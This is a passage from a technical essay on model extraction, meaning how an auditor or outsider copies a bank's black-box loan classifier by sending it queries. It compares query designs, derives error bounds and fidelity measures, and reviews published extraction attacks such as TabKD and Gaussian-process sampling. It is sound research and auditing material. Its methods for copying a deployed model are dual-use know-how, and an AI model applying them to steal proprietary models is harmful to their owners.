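where c depends only on the number of features. There is no logarithm, because the large holes are too rare to affect the average. For two features c = 1/π, so an outsider who sends the bank 100 random queries should expect an error of √2/(10π), or 4.5 per cent. The 10 × 10 grid gave 5 per cent with the threshold at 1 and 2.4 per cent with the threshold at 1.05. Whether the grid beats random queries therefore depends on where the boundary happens to fall between its rows, which the outsider can't know in advance. Averaged over thresholds near 1, the grid's error is about 3.3 per cent.

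The formula can also be solved for the number of random queries that give an average error of 5 per cent. For the rule with equally weighted features, ignoring the edges of the box, the estimate is about 81 queries with two features, 12,700 with five and 71 million with ten. These numbers are far lower than the estimates based on the band, but they still grow exponentially with the number of features.

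### The most that placement can save

How much lower could the average distance go with perfect placement? Away from the edges of the box, the chance that none of n random queries is within r of a given place is about exp(−nVrᵈ). Adding this up over all r gives an average distance of

Γ(1 + 1/d) · (nV)^(−1/d),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Krieg and Sonnleitner (2020), in *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions*, derive the same value as the limit for large n.

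For any other design, the balls of radius r around the queries cover at most nVrᵈ of the box, so at least 1 − nVrᵈ of it is farther than r from every query. Adding that up until it reaches zero gives a floor on the average distance:

(d/(d + 1)) · (nV)^(−1/d).

A design could reach the floor only if equal balls could fill the box without overlapping, which is impossible with two or more features. Dividing the floor by the random value shows how much an ideal design could shorten the average distance with the same n. Raising that ratio to the power d gives the fraction of the random design's queries that an ideal design would need to achieve the same average distance.

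| Features | Shorter average distance, same n | Queries saved, same average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50% | at most 50% |
| 2 | at most 25% | at most 43% |
| 5 | at most 9% | at most 38% |
| 10 | at most 4% | at most 37% |

With two features, (2/3)/Γ(1.5) = 0.752, and 0.752² = 0.566, a saving of 43 per cent. A square grid already saves 41 per cent, so more elaborate designs can add almost nothing on this measure.

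As features are added, the saving in queries levels off at about 34 per cent while the gain in distance shrinks towards zero. *Reformulation of the Covering and Quantizer Problems as Ground States* (2010) gives the corresponding bounds for the average squared distance, which go back to Zador and also converge as d grows. The two columns are consistent because in high dimensions a tiny change in distance requires a large change in n. The first column matters more to an auditor with a fixed query budget and ten features, for whom even ideal placement brings queries only 4 per cent closer.

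These limits concern average distance, so they don't rule out larger savings for a particular boundary, such as a threshold on income alone.

### What the edges of the box change

The figures above assume that the balls around the queries lie almost entirely inside the box. With ten features and 1,000 queries, the average distance would be about 0.43, so most balls extend outside the box. The lower bound still holds, because these balls cover less of the box. But the formula for random queries underestimates the distance, so the 37 per cent limit no longer applies.

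Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2020) studied this situation, with 5 to 20 features and few points, in *Efficient quantization and weak covering of high dimensional cubes*. Their results for ten features, rescaled to the unit box, are below.

| Design | Queries | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol | 1,024 | 0.256 |
| Grid with every feature at 0.25 or 0.75 | 1,024 | 0.208 |
| Half of such a grid, moved slightly inward | 512 | 0.231 |

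The formula for random points without edges would give 0.190 for 1,024 queries, lower than any of these. The half grid uses half as many queries as the Sobol points and still beats them. Random queries would probably do no better than Sobol queries here, because *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) found the two almost equivalent at covering high-dimensional boxes. So it is possible to cut the number of queries by more than half in ten dimensions, at least when measured by average squared distance.

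The grid has a clear lead in squared distance because its points keep away from the edges, but most of that lead disappears when the designs are compared on fidelity. Suppose the bank adds up ten equally weighted features and approves totals of at least 5. A nearest-label surrogate trained on the 1,024-point grid approves anyone with at least five features above 0.5, and it misclassifies 18.3 per cent of applicants drawn uniformly from the box. With a threshold of 5.25, the error is 15.0 per cent. For random queries, Reitzner and colleagues' formula gives an error of about 15 per cent, which is probably an underestimate because the formula leaves out the edges.

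Edges have an even greater effect on the fill distance. A ball centred on an edge of the ten-dimensional box, where nine of the features are at their limits, has only 1/512 of its volume inside the box, so random queries are very likely to leave at least one such ball empty. By Reznikov and Saff's formula, this edge effect raises the number of random queries needed for a given fill distance more than fiftyfold with ten features, but does not change it with two.

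Noonan and Zhigljavsky advise "do not try to cover the vertices". With 512 queries on half of the grid points whose coordinates are all 0.25 or 0.75, the fill distance is 1.06, yet 99 per cent of the box is within 0.62 of a query. An auditor can ignore the remaining 1 per cent for most purposes, unless the bank has a special rule for applicants who are extreme on nearly every feature.

### When random points are as good as any

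Krieg and Sonnleitner reached a stronger conclusion about random points for smooth functions. They consider functions whose derivatives up to order s have a finite average p-th power, and they measure approximation error by averaging its q-th power and taking the q-th root. This is the average error when q = 1, and it approaches the largest error as q goes to infinity.

If q is smaller than p, the worst-case error with random points shrinks at the same rate as with the best possible points. Otherwise, n random points do as well as n/ln n optimal ones, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, 10,000 random points would do as well as about 1,100 optimal ones.

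An average error can converge at the usual rate even when the design leaves some large holes. Suppose a design of n queries over d features covers a region well except for one empty ball. Krieg and Sonnleitner show that the ball's radius can exceed the usual n^(−1/d) by a factor of n^(1/(γ+d)) before the rate gets worse, where γ = s/(1/q − 1/p). For two features, functions with bounded second derivatives (s = 2, p = ∞) and an ordinary average error (q = 1), γ is 2 and the factor is n^(1/4). With 10,000 queries, the hole could be on the order of ten times wider than normal without worsening the rate.

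An auditor can use this result if the target model returns probabilities that vary smoothly and the auditor cares about the surrogate's average error in those probabilities. The result does not cover labels, because the theorem requires s to be greater than d/p, which makes every function in the class continuous, and a label jumps at the boundary. Designs with the same optimal rate can also need different numbers of queries. For example, a design that always needed a third as many queries as random points would have the same rate. Krieg and Sonnleitner leave open how the constants depend on the number of features.

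### Fixed and adaptive rates

When queries return labels, n queries fixed in advance give an error of order n^(−1/d) for a boundary with no assumed shape, where d is the number of features. Choosing queries adaptively improves the exponent because it can skip parts of the box far from the boundary.

Suppose the bank never penalizes extra savings, so that at any given values of the other features there is at most one level of savings at which the decision flips. Divide each of the other d − 1 features into m slices, which makes m^(d−1) columns running along the savings axis. In each column the outsider can find the flip to within 1/m by repeated halving, in about log₂ m queries. If the boundary isn't too steep, the error is then on the order of 1/m, and the total is

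m^(d−1) · log₂ m

queries, compared with mᵈ for a full grid. Apart from the logarithm, the error now shrinks as n^(−1/(d−1)). Castro, Willett and Nowak (2005), in *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*, give n^(−1/d) and n^(−1/(d−1)) as the best rates for fixed and adaptive queries on functions that are constant on each side of a boundary, even when the answers contain noise.

For two features and m = 100, the columns take about 700 queries and the grid takes 10,000. For ten features and m = 10, the columns take about 4 billion and the grid takes 10 billion. Adaptive queries in effect remove one feature from the problem, which helps a lot with two features but only a little with ten. Halving the error with ten features still takes 512 times as many queries, compared with 1,024 times for the grid.

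The improved rate also depends on a reasonably simple boundary. In *Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification with Selective Sampling*, Joseph, Abu Bakr and Lugo (2018) examined a nearest-label surrogate with selectively chosen queries. For each query, the method draws several candidates at random and sends the one whose neighbouring queries have the most mixed labels. They proved that, under mild conditions, the surrogate's predictions eventually become correct almost everywhere, but they could not determine how quickly.

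They also constructed a case in which a sensible-looking adaptive rule makes the surrogate steadily worse. One class consists of the point 0 and a series of ever narrower intervals approaching it. The rule always queries midway between two earlier queries with different labels, and each new query lands just outside one of the intervals. The surrogate then corrects part of the line but newly mislabels a slightly larger part. Few loan rules look like this, but the example shows why halving needs some assumption about how often the label can flip.

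### Why the right kind of surrogate needs far fewer queries

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features when each neighbourhood of the box is treated separately. With a nearest-label surrogate, for example, queries about poor applicants don't improve predictions about rich ones. If the outsider knows that the bank adds income and savings and compares the total with a threshold, two answers can narrow down the boundary across the whole square. A refusal at (0.4, 0.5) and an approval at (0.5, 0.55) place the threshold for all applicants between 0.9 and 1.05.

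A linear rule with d features has d weights and a threshold. Suppose each of these d + 1 numbers can take 1,024 values, so that there are M = 1,024^(d+1) possible rules, and the target model is one of them. The outsider sends n random queries and picks any rule that fits all the answers. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs fits all n answers with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such rule survives is therefore below M · e^(−εn). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to send

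n = (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε

queries. Since ln M = 6.93(d + 1), the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features and not exponentially. The table sets this guarantee, with ε and δ both 5 per cent, beside the earlier estimates for the nearest-label surrogate.

| Features | Nearest-label surrogate, average error of 5% | Linear surrogate, error of at most 5% with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
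| 2 | 81 | 476 |
| 5 | 12,700 | 892 |
| 10 | 71 million | 1,585 |

The linear surrogate's column gives a worst-case guarantee and the other column gives an average, which is the only reason the linear surrogate seems worse with two features. It would usually need fewer queries than its column shows, and an outsider who can choose queries adaptively or see probabilities needs fewer still.

Query placement matters less here too, because the guarantee already holds for random queries. A space-filling design could improve the constant, but the large reduction in queries comes from choosing the right form of surrogate. This fits Unceta and colleagues' results on the musk data sets, where logistic copies of linear classifiers did far better than decision trees.

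The same calculation works for more complex surrogates if the target is among the models they can represent. A neural network with 100,000 weights, each with 1,024 possible values, would need about 14 million random queries for the same guarantee, whether it had ten features or a thousand. In practice, networks can need far fewer queries, as Oliynyk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogates did.

If a surrogate's form is too simple, more queries won't remove its error. No linear surrogate can copy the fraud check that passes applicants in a two-by-two chessboard pattern, so its error would level off at a high value. A nearest-label surrogate would copy that check well with a few hundred queries. An auditor who doesn't know the target's form can train several kinds of surrogate on the same queries, which takes more computing time but no further answers, and then see which one agrees best with the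 target on fresh inputs.

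## Measuring the copy and comparing designs fairly

How well a surrogate agrees with its target on fresh inputs depends on which inputs the auditor picks. Write t(x) for the target model's class at input x and s(x) for the surrogate's. Fidelity over a distribution D is

F = P(s(x) = t(x)), with x drawn from D.

The auditor estimates it by drawing m test points from D and counting the share on which the two classes match.

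Tramèr and colleagues measured one surrogate of a neural network on two distributions. After 1,112 queries it agreed with the target on 98.2 per cent of held-out census records but only 94.3 per cent of uniform random points. After 11,125 queries both figures were above 99.9 per cent.

The gap can be far wider for images. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing classifier on the same labelled images, changing only the random seeds. The copies agreed on 93.4 per cent of test images but 60.2 per cent of uniformly random ones. An auditor who scored image surrogates on random pixels would therefore see large differences caused by the seeds alone.

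### Four scores for the same two copies

Suppose the bank runs a fraud check that flags only applicants with income below 0.1 and savings above 0.9. The flagged corner covers 1 per cent of the square and holds 2 per cent of real applicants. A lenient surrogate passes everyone. A strict surrogate flags a corner twice as wide and twice as tall, and the extra area holds another 0.5 per cent of real applicants.

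| Test distribution | Formula | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | P(s = t) | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Uniform over the square | P(s = t) | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Uniform, within 0.05 of the boundary | P(s = t, given x is in the band) | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Real applicants, averaged over K classes | (1/K) Σ_c P(s = t, given t = c) | 50.0% | 99.7% |

The strict surrogate scores higher on real applicants and on the class average, but the lenient one scores higher on uniform points and near the boundary, although it has learned nothing about fraud.

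Comparing each score with that of a constant answer exposes the problem. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines such a score for probabilities, and the same idea works for labels:

skill = 1 − (1 − F)/(1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the fidelity of a surrogate that always gives the most common class. The lenient surrogate has a skill of zero on any distribution where most inputs pass. The strict one scores 0.75 on real applicants and −2 on uniform points. Skill doesn't change which surrogate ranks higher on a given distribution, but it stops 99 per cent from looking impressive when a constant answer achieves it.

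Overall fidelity is the average of the fidelity in each part of the region, weighted by that part's share of the test points. A small part can therefore have low fidelity with little effect on the average. Burger fitted simple surrogates around 50 points on a neural network's decision boundary, to explain the network rather than to copy it. The mean squared difference in probabilities was 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 of those points and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3 per cent of the test points fell within that distance, so the larger error there had little effect on the overall figure.

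Researchers often measure closeness near the boundary by transferability, the share of slightly altered inputs that fool the surrogate and also fool the target. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* lists 12 papers that report it. Their scores aren't comparable because the maximum alteration allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger alterations generally transfer more easily. An auditor who reports agreement near the boundary should also give the width of the band around it.

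The choice of distribution doesn't always matter. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, scored copies of tree-based models on 3,000 uniform points and on real test records, and found the same trends on both. But *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, points out that real records can miss whole branches of a decision tree, so its authors prefer to include uniform points when someone claims to have recovered the full function. For the bank, both scores are worth reporting, because real applicants show how well an outsider could predict actual decisions and uniform points show how well the design covered the region.

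### How uncertain a fidelity score is

With m independent test points, the standard error of a fidelity score follows the same formula as that of the bank's approved share:

√(F(1 − F)/m).

For a fidelity of 95 per cent measured on 1,000 points, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about 1.4 points either way. If two designs lead to scores of 95 and 96 per cent on separate sets of 1,000 points, the margin on the difference is 1.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin on a single score to half a point takes about 7,300 test points. Tramèr and colleagues used 10,000 uniform points and found the estimates stable.

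Averaging accuracy by class requires even more test points. Only about 20 of 1,000 real applicants are flagged. If a surrogate gets 90 per cent of flagged applicants right, the standard error for that class is 6.7 points, which contributes 3.4 points to the standard error of the class average. The auditor can fix this by drawing extra test points from the rare class, as long as the overall score still weights each class by its true share.

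Testing both surrogates on the same points makes the difference between them more precise, because points that are easy or hard for both cancel out. Let b be the share of points that only the first surrogate gets right and c the share that only the second gets right. The difference in fidelity is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/m).

Suppose both surrogates are right on 945 of 1,000 shared points, only the first is right on 5, only the second on 15, and neither on 35. The scores are again 95 and 96 per cent, but the margin of error on the difference is 0.9 points instead of 1.8. The second surrogate is probably better.

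That conclusion applies only to the two surrogates tested, not to the designs that produced them. Changing the random start moves the queries, and changing the training seed produces a different surrogate, so fidelity can vary between runs. If its standard deviation between runs is 2 points, five runs per design leave a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference between the designs' averages. Fifty runs per design reduce it to 0.8 points. Adding test points doesn't reduce this error. The choice of test points adds a separate error, which remains however many runs are scored on the same points.

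The number of runs varies widely between papers. Khouna and colleagues averaged over five seeds. *Marich* (2023) shows box plots of agreement from five runs for each of ten extracted models. *DualCF* (2022) averages 100 runs at every query count and reports the standard deviation beside each average. The standard deviation matters as well as the average because an outsider makes only one attempt. A design that averages 93 per cent but sometimes reaches 98 may worry the bank more than one that always gives 94.

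### When Sobol test points help

Fidelity on uniform inputs is the share of the input space's volume where the surrogate agrees with the target, so scrambled Sobol test points can estimate it more accurately than random ones. As with other volumes, the gain shrinks as features are added. It also shrinks as the surrogate improves, because the region of disagreement becomes too thin to contain whole boxes of the kind that Sobol points sample evenly.

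The effect is easy to calculate for a simpler design that puts one random test point in each of 32 × 32 boxes. If the bank's rule is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and the surrogate's threshold is 1.1, fidelity is 90.5 per cent and the strip where they disagree is several boxes wide. The design reduces the standard error from 0.92 percentage points with purely random test points to 0.38. With a surrogate threshold of 1.005, fidelity is 99.5 per cent, but the strip is much thinner than a box and the standard error barely falls, from 0.22 to 0.21. Scrambled Sobol points are also spread evenly across boxes of other shapes, but the diagonal strip cuts across those too.

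Sobol test points need their own scramble. With one feature, the first eight unscrambled points are multiples of 1/8, and the next eight lie midway between them. An auditor who trained on the first block and tested on the second would test only at the places farthest from any query, and would probably understate how well the Sobol design did. This problem doesn't arise with real applicants, because the auditor can't choose their positions.

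### A fair comparison in steps

The closest precedent for such a test comes from computer experiments. *The Problem with Assessing Statistical Methods* (Arnold and Loeppky, 2015) describes a comparison of seven designs, including simple random points, random and maximin Latin hypercubes, and Sobol points. The comparison used 24 test functions, three sample sizes and 50 versions of each design, with separate test data. For extraction, an auditor could proceed as follows.

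1. Fix the region, the mapping from the unit cube to real features, and what the target returns. Every design gets the same ones.
2. Choose several target models whose boundaries differ, such as a logistic regression, a decision tree and a neural network. A single target can make a design look good by accident, as when the bank's diagonal happens to run midway between two rows of a grid.
3. Set the query budgets, for example 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, which suit Sobol designs and are no handicap to the others. Build a new Latin hypercube or centroidal design for each budget, unless the outsider would have to extend an old one.
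4. Use one kind of surrogate for all the designs, with the same range of settings and the same number of attempts at tuning. If tuning needs labels from the target, count them. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* recommends including validation labels in the query budget, so an outsider who holds back 100 of 500 answers has 400 left for training.
5. Repeat each design from many random starts, with a new training seed each time. That means fresh draws for random queries, new orderings for Latin hypercubes, new scrambles for Sobol points and new starting positions for Lloyd's algorithm.
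6. Score every surrogate on the same test points, which nobody has used for training or tuning. In *Careful What You Wish For* (2022), neither target nor surrogate had seen the test data.
7. Plot fidelity against the number of queries, with the spread between runs, separately for each target.

Arnold and Loeppky made their 50 versions by permuting the columns of each design, which in the loan example means swapping income and savings. This preserves the spacing but changes where the points fall relative to the boundary. Two features allow only two permutations, but mirroring one or both features as well gives up to eight versions. Comparing the versions measures how much the results depend on the alignment between points and boundary, but not how much they vary between scrambles or between runs of Lloyd's algorithm.

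Comparing four designs at four budgets, with 20 starts and five targets, requires 1,600 surrogates and up to 768,000 queries. Normally, only a target's owner, or someone training their own targets, could run a comparison this large.

To summarize many runs, Arnold and Loeppky divide each error by the error of a constant prediction, then plot the share of runs whose ratio falls below each value. They argue that one such curve per design makes a consistent winner easier to see than dozens of box plots. The auditor should still check each target separately, since a design can win on average by doing very well on a single kind of boundary. Twenty starts on one target are also weak evidence about other targets. Burger similarly warns that ten random splits of one data set are not ten independent data sets.

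### Fidelity at a fixed budget or queries at a fixed fidelity

Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting both the full curve and the number of queries each method needs to reach the same fidelity. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines extraction as reaching fidelity t within q queries.

The two comparisons can give very different impressions of the same design. If the error shrinks as n^(−1/d), as it does for a nearest-label surrogate, then cutting it from 5 to 4 per cent takes (5/4)^d times as many queries. That is 1.6 times as many with two features and 9.3 times with ten. A design that gains one point of fidelity might therefore save about a third of the queries with two features and nearly nine tenths with ten.

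Finding the crossing point requires frequent measurements. Khouna and colleagues recorded fidelity every 20 queries. Some runs may never reach the chosen level. Leaving them out would make an unreliable design look better than it is, so the auditor should report what share of runs reached that level.

### Faults that spoil a comparison

Reporting the best of several retrained surrogates favors the design that was retrained most often. If scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs beats the true average by about 1.2 points and the best of 20 by about 1.9, even when the designs are equally good. Choosing the best moment to stop training also inflates the score. For some of their experiments, Jagielski and colleagues instead took the median of the last 20 saved versions of each surrogate.

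Khouna and colleagues kept only the best configuration of two rival attacks. This favours the rivals, which makes a win over them more convincing, but a comparison meant to favour no method should tune every design equally.

Another mistake is to change the surrogate along with the design. In Podhajski and colleagues' attack on Reddit data, the encoder helped far more than k-means selection did, so anyone who changed both at once and credited the selection with the whole gain would have overstated its effect about sixfold. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies of explanations have this flaw. One attack for identifying training records combined explanations with a new way of querying, but even without explanations it did much better than older attacks. They recommend holding the attacker's knowledge, budget and method fixed and changing only the component being tested. For query designs,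 the baseline is the same attack with uniform random queries.

Results from different papers rarely meet that standard. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* sorts 47 papers on copying image classifiers into 24 combinations of the attacker's data, the outputs the target returns, and whether the surrogate has the target's architecture. No combination has more than 11 papers, and a quarter have none. Only 18 of the 47 report whether the surrogate started with pretrained weights, which can raise fidelity before the first query.

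Test points that were also queries inflate measured fidelity because a flexible surrogate memorises their labels. If 100 of 1,000 test points are old queries and the surrogate's true fidelity is 90 per cent, its measured fidelity is 91 per cent. When queries and test points come from the same small pool, the inflation grows with the query budget, so fidelity appears to rise faster with the budget than it does.

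Selective publication distorts the record in a similar way. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* urges researchers to publish negative results. A careful study that found no difference between query designs would be useful, because auditors could then use random queries and work on the region or the surrogate instead.

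## What experiments show about evenly spread queries

No published experiment appears to compare Latin hypercube, Sobol or centroidal Voronoi queries with uniform random ones in model extraction. In the closest positive result, Podhajski and colleagues extracted graph networks more successfully with k-means queries than with random ones, but they chose the queries from a pool of existing records. The extraction experiments that place queries freely in a box each use either evenly spread queries or random ones, but not both.

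Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, used Latin hypercube queries to copy three support vector machines, which returned a confidence with each class. They needed the copies to search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence. They sent each target 50,000 queries and trained a neural network to predict the confidence. The copies explained 99 per cent of the variation in confidence for the targets with two and six features, and 86 per cent for the target with ten.

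They had no random baseline, so these figures don't show whether the Latin hypercube helped. It could hardly have mattered with two features. If the target adds up equally weighted features, even a nearest-label surrogate trained on 50,000 random queries would get only about 0.2 per cent of inputs wrong, according to Reitzner and colleagues' formula. With ten features the error rises to about 10 per cent, so a better design could help more. Bennette and colleagues themselves suggest replacing the Latin hypercube with real records if enough are available, especially for images and text.

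### Random queries against a method that spreads them

The most informative experiment is in *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies*. The targets were small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of five neurons, trained on six public data sets. They returned only labels. The experiment compared four ways of placing up to a million queries in a box that held about 99 per cent of the values of each feature:

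- uniform random sampling
- boundary search, which looks for places where the label flips and then queries both sides, and which draws half of its queries at random
- a Gaussian-process method, which mostly sends queries to places far from earlier ones
- Jacobian sampling, which steps away from earlier queries in directions that depend on a surrogate's gradient.

The experiments trained four surrogates on each set of queries: a logistic regression, a decision tree, a network with the target's own architecture, and a deeper network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. With six data sets, this gives 24 comparisons between any two methods. The surrogates were scored on ten million uniform random test points per data set, balanced so that every class counted equally. Random sampling performed best overall with large query budgets.

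| Random sampling against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary search | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| Gaussian-process method | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| Jacobian sampling | 19 | 5 | 0 |

The Gaussian-process method is not a space-filling design, because it uses the target's answers, but it comes close to one. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives every place a predicted value and a variance. The variance is small near existing queries and large far from them, and with fixed settings it depends only on where the queries are, not on their labels. The method looks for places with a high value of

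variance × [1 + 10 · f²(1 − f)²],

where f is the fractional part of the predicted label. If the two classes are numbered 0 and 1, a prediction of 0.5 means that the place is probably on the decision boundary. The term f²(1 − f)² is then 1/16, its largest value, and raises the score by 62.5 per cent. The answers can't raise it any further, so a place on the estimated boundary loses to a place elsewhere whose variance is more than 1.625 times as large. In a two-feature illustration, the queries were well spread and showed little visible preference for the boundary.

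The ten-to-one result is probably weaker evidence against spreading queries out than it looks, because the method stops spreading them evenly when the budget is large. To save computing time, it calculates the variance from at most 1,000 earlier queries, chosen at random. Once it has sent 100,000, it ignores 99 per cent of them, and a new query can land right beside one of those. Its poor record at large budgets is therefore probably a poor guide to how a design that stays even at any size, such as a Sobol sequence, would perform.

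Jacobian sampling never beat random sampling. Its queries lined up along diagonals and left much of the box empty. Severe clumping therefore hurts, even if removing the mild clumping of random points may not help much.

The other counts are weaker evidence than they seem. If two methods were equally good and each decided comparison were a coin toss, a given one would win at least 8 of 11 about 11 per cent of the time and at least 10 of 11 about 0.6 per cent of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent, because four surrogates were trained on each set of queries. One of the six data sets, on liver disease, also had doubtful test points. A network with the target's architecture, trained on all ten million test points, disagreed with the target on 8 per cent of those points and on 38.5 per cent of the original records, with classes weighted equally.

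The scoring may also have favoured random sampling. The random queries came from the same uniform distribution as the test points, apart from class balancing, while boundary search put many of its queries in a thin part of the box. The methods might have ranked differently on real records.

### Why the ranking changes with the budget and the surrogate

The Gaussian-process method did comparatively better when there were few queries. A small number of random queries leaves large gaps, some of which may contain a whole stretch of the boundary. A method that starts by filling the largest gaps finds these stretches sooner. As the number of queries grows, random queries fill the gaps too.

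A logistic regression also stops improving once it has found the best flat boundary, wherever further queries are placed. This probably explains many of the 13 ties. The paper reports that with enough queries, the copies converge to the same quality whichever method placed the queries.

They call the Gaussian-process method the most promising of the four, although it beat random sampling only once and took much longer to compute. That makes sense for an outsider who can get only a few answers, but less sense for a firm that queries its own model for free. They also advise against random sampling when one class fills a much smaller volume than the others.

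Boundary search worked well with logistic regression surrogates. In the loan example, about 14 of 100 random applicants lie within 0.05 of the diagonal. Boundary search could put as many as 57 there, 7 from its random half and 50 from the search. Those extra applicants help a linear surrogate, which only needs to learn the position and slope of one line.

Decision trees did best with random queries, probably because a tree has to learn each part of the box separately. They also improved slowly as the budget grew.

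The neural networks generally made the best copies. On two data sets, the deeper network did significantly better than the smaller one, which had the same architecture as the target. An auditor who used only the smaller network on those data sets might see the scores level off early and wrongly conclude that more or better-placed queries would not help.

### Adding a few distant queries

Magara and colleagues measured the effect of adding a few queries far from the others to an attack that mostly explores near its starting points. The attack starts from one real record per class and changes a few features at a time. The extra step generates new candidates by mixing and altering those records, discards any that are too unlike them, and repeatedly picks the candidate farthest from the inputs it already has. It adds at most 15 queries, out of a total budget of 100 or 1,000.

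Across five data sets and five kinds of target, the distant queries raised fidelity by 1.8 points on average. The average gain was 6.4 points for naive Bayes targets, which classify an input by estimating how each feature is distributed within each class. But most of the improvement came from the naive Bayes target on the Adult income data, where fidelity rose by 34 points. Without that case, fidelity rose by an average of about half a point across the other 24 combinations and fell by an average of about half a point for the other four naive Bayes targets.

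The distant queries probably improved the attack by reaching a large region it had missed. Fifteen queries can be enough because each is also a starting point for further exploration. The experiment divided each data set only once and used a target that returned probabilities. Magara and colleagues report that the extra step can hurt when fidelity is already high. The baseline explored outward from a few records, whereas a uniform random design already reaches distant parts of the box, so it would have less to gain.

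### Covering every pair of features

TabKD, the method of Pereira and colleagues, spreads its queries over pairs of features. It divides each feature into eight bins, so each pair has 64 combinations. With 14 features, there are 91 pairs and 5,824 combinations in all. A generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into inputs, learns to produce all the combinations of a pair equally often. It also learns to find inputs for which the surrogate and the target give different predictions, so the queries are adaptive.

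Pereira and colleagues compared TabKD with five other methods on four data sets and four kinds of target, all of which returned probabilities. Two of the other methods used counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that receive a different class. The remaining three were Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack, a generator trained to produce inputs for which the target's predictions are uncertain, and a method that selects informative queries in stages. TabKD had the highest agreement in 14 of 16 cases. The table shows its lead over the best other method in each case, in percentage points.

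| Data set | Neural network | XGBoost | Random forest | TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.4 | 2.5 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| Credit | 6.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Breast cancer | 7.9 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Mushroom | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

XGBoost is an ensemble of decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, and TabTransformer is a neural network for tabular data. The median lead is 2.5 points. The breast cancer test set has only about 114 records, so a lead of 7.9 points there amounts to nine records.

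TabKD may have had a larger query budget than its rivals. Pereira and colleagues state a budget of 9,600 queries for the rivals. TabKD trains for 630 steps with 128 inputs each, and most of those inputs are new. If each new input counts as a query, TabKD used about eight times as many queries as its rivals. Pereira and colleagues also had to rewrite three of the rivals from published descriptions, which may have made them weaker than the originals.

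None of the rivals simply spread queries evenly or drew them all at random, although random queries cover pairs of features very well. If the bins have equal widths, a uniform random query falls in any given combination with probability 1/64. After n queries, the expected number of empty combinations is

5,824 × (63/64)ⁿ,

which is about 2 for n = 500 and practically zero for n = 1,000. An outsider with 9,600 random queries would have about 150 in each combination. So if TabKD has an advantage over random queries, it probably comes from where it puts the bin boundaries or from its search for disagreements, not from reaching more pairs.

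Excluding the Adult dataset, where training may have gone wrong, equal-width bins lowered scores by only 1.4 points on average, and TabKD still beat the best rival with them in 11 of 12 cases. This suggests that fitting the bins to the target is often unnecessary. These results don't show that even coverage caused TabKD's lead, because the generator was still searching for disagreements.

Agreement also rose during training as the queries covered more combinations. But by then the surrogate had also seen more answers and trained for longer, so agreement would probably have risen anyway. A better test would remove only the coverage goal.

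### How much farther apart the queries can be

Kamath compared the spacing of several designs without fitting any surrogates. The next table gives the average distance from each query to the nearest other query. The last column is for a design that draws 250 random candidates for each new query and keeps the one farthest from the existing queries. Each figure averages 20 or 50 repetitions.

| Features | Queries | Random | Latin hypercube | Farthest candidate |
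|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.138 | 0.151 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.115 | 0.122 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.576 |

With two features, neighbouring points in the Latin hypercube were 17 per cent farther apart than those in a random sample, even though Kamath had made only a limited search for a good arrangement. With ten features, the difference was 0.6 per cent. The farthest-candidate design's advantage over random sampling fell from 70 per cent with two features to 13 per cent with ten. Kamath praised the spacing of centroidal Voronoi designs but left them out of this comparison because they are hard to extend.

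These distances don't depend on the target model, so they apply equally to labels and smooth outputs. However, spacing queries further apart doesn't always bring them closer to the applicants whose labels the surrogate has to predict. Four queries at the corners of the unit square are twice as far from their nearest neighbours as four queries at the centres of its quarters, but the average applicant is also twice as far from the nearest query. Designs that maximize spacing tend to put queries at the edges, so they could increase fidelity much less than they increase spacing.

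Kamath avoided comparing surrogate accuracy because the result depends heavily on the test function, the number of samples and chance. An earlier comparison that Kamath cites did measure accuracy, using Gaussian-process surrogates and functions of two to ten inputs. Centroidal Voronoi designs had better spacing than optimized Latin hypercubes, but which design gave the most accurate surrogate depended on the function. For classifiers, the best design probably depends on the decision boundary, since a Latin hypercube suits a boundary parallel to an axis but not a chessboard pattern.

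### Even and adaptive designs on smooth functions

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate modeling for probability distribution estimation*, tested whether adaptive designs estimate the whole distribution of a function's output, including its rare extremes, better than an evenly spread design. They used 16 functions with 2 to 21 inputs, including simulations of a truss and two building frames. They combined three kinds of surrogate with four ways of adding runs and repeated each combination ten times on each function, for 1,920 analyses in total. Most analyses used at most 140 to 300 runs, depending on the number of inputs.

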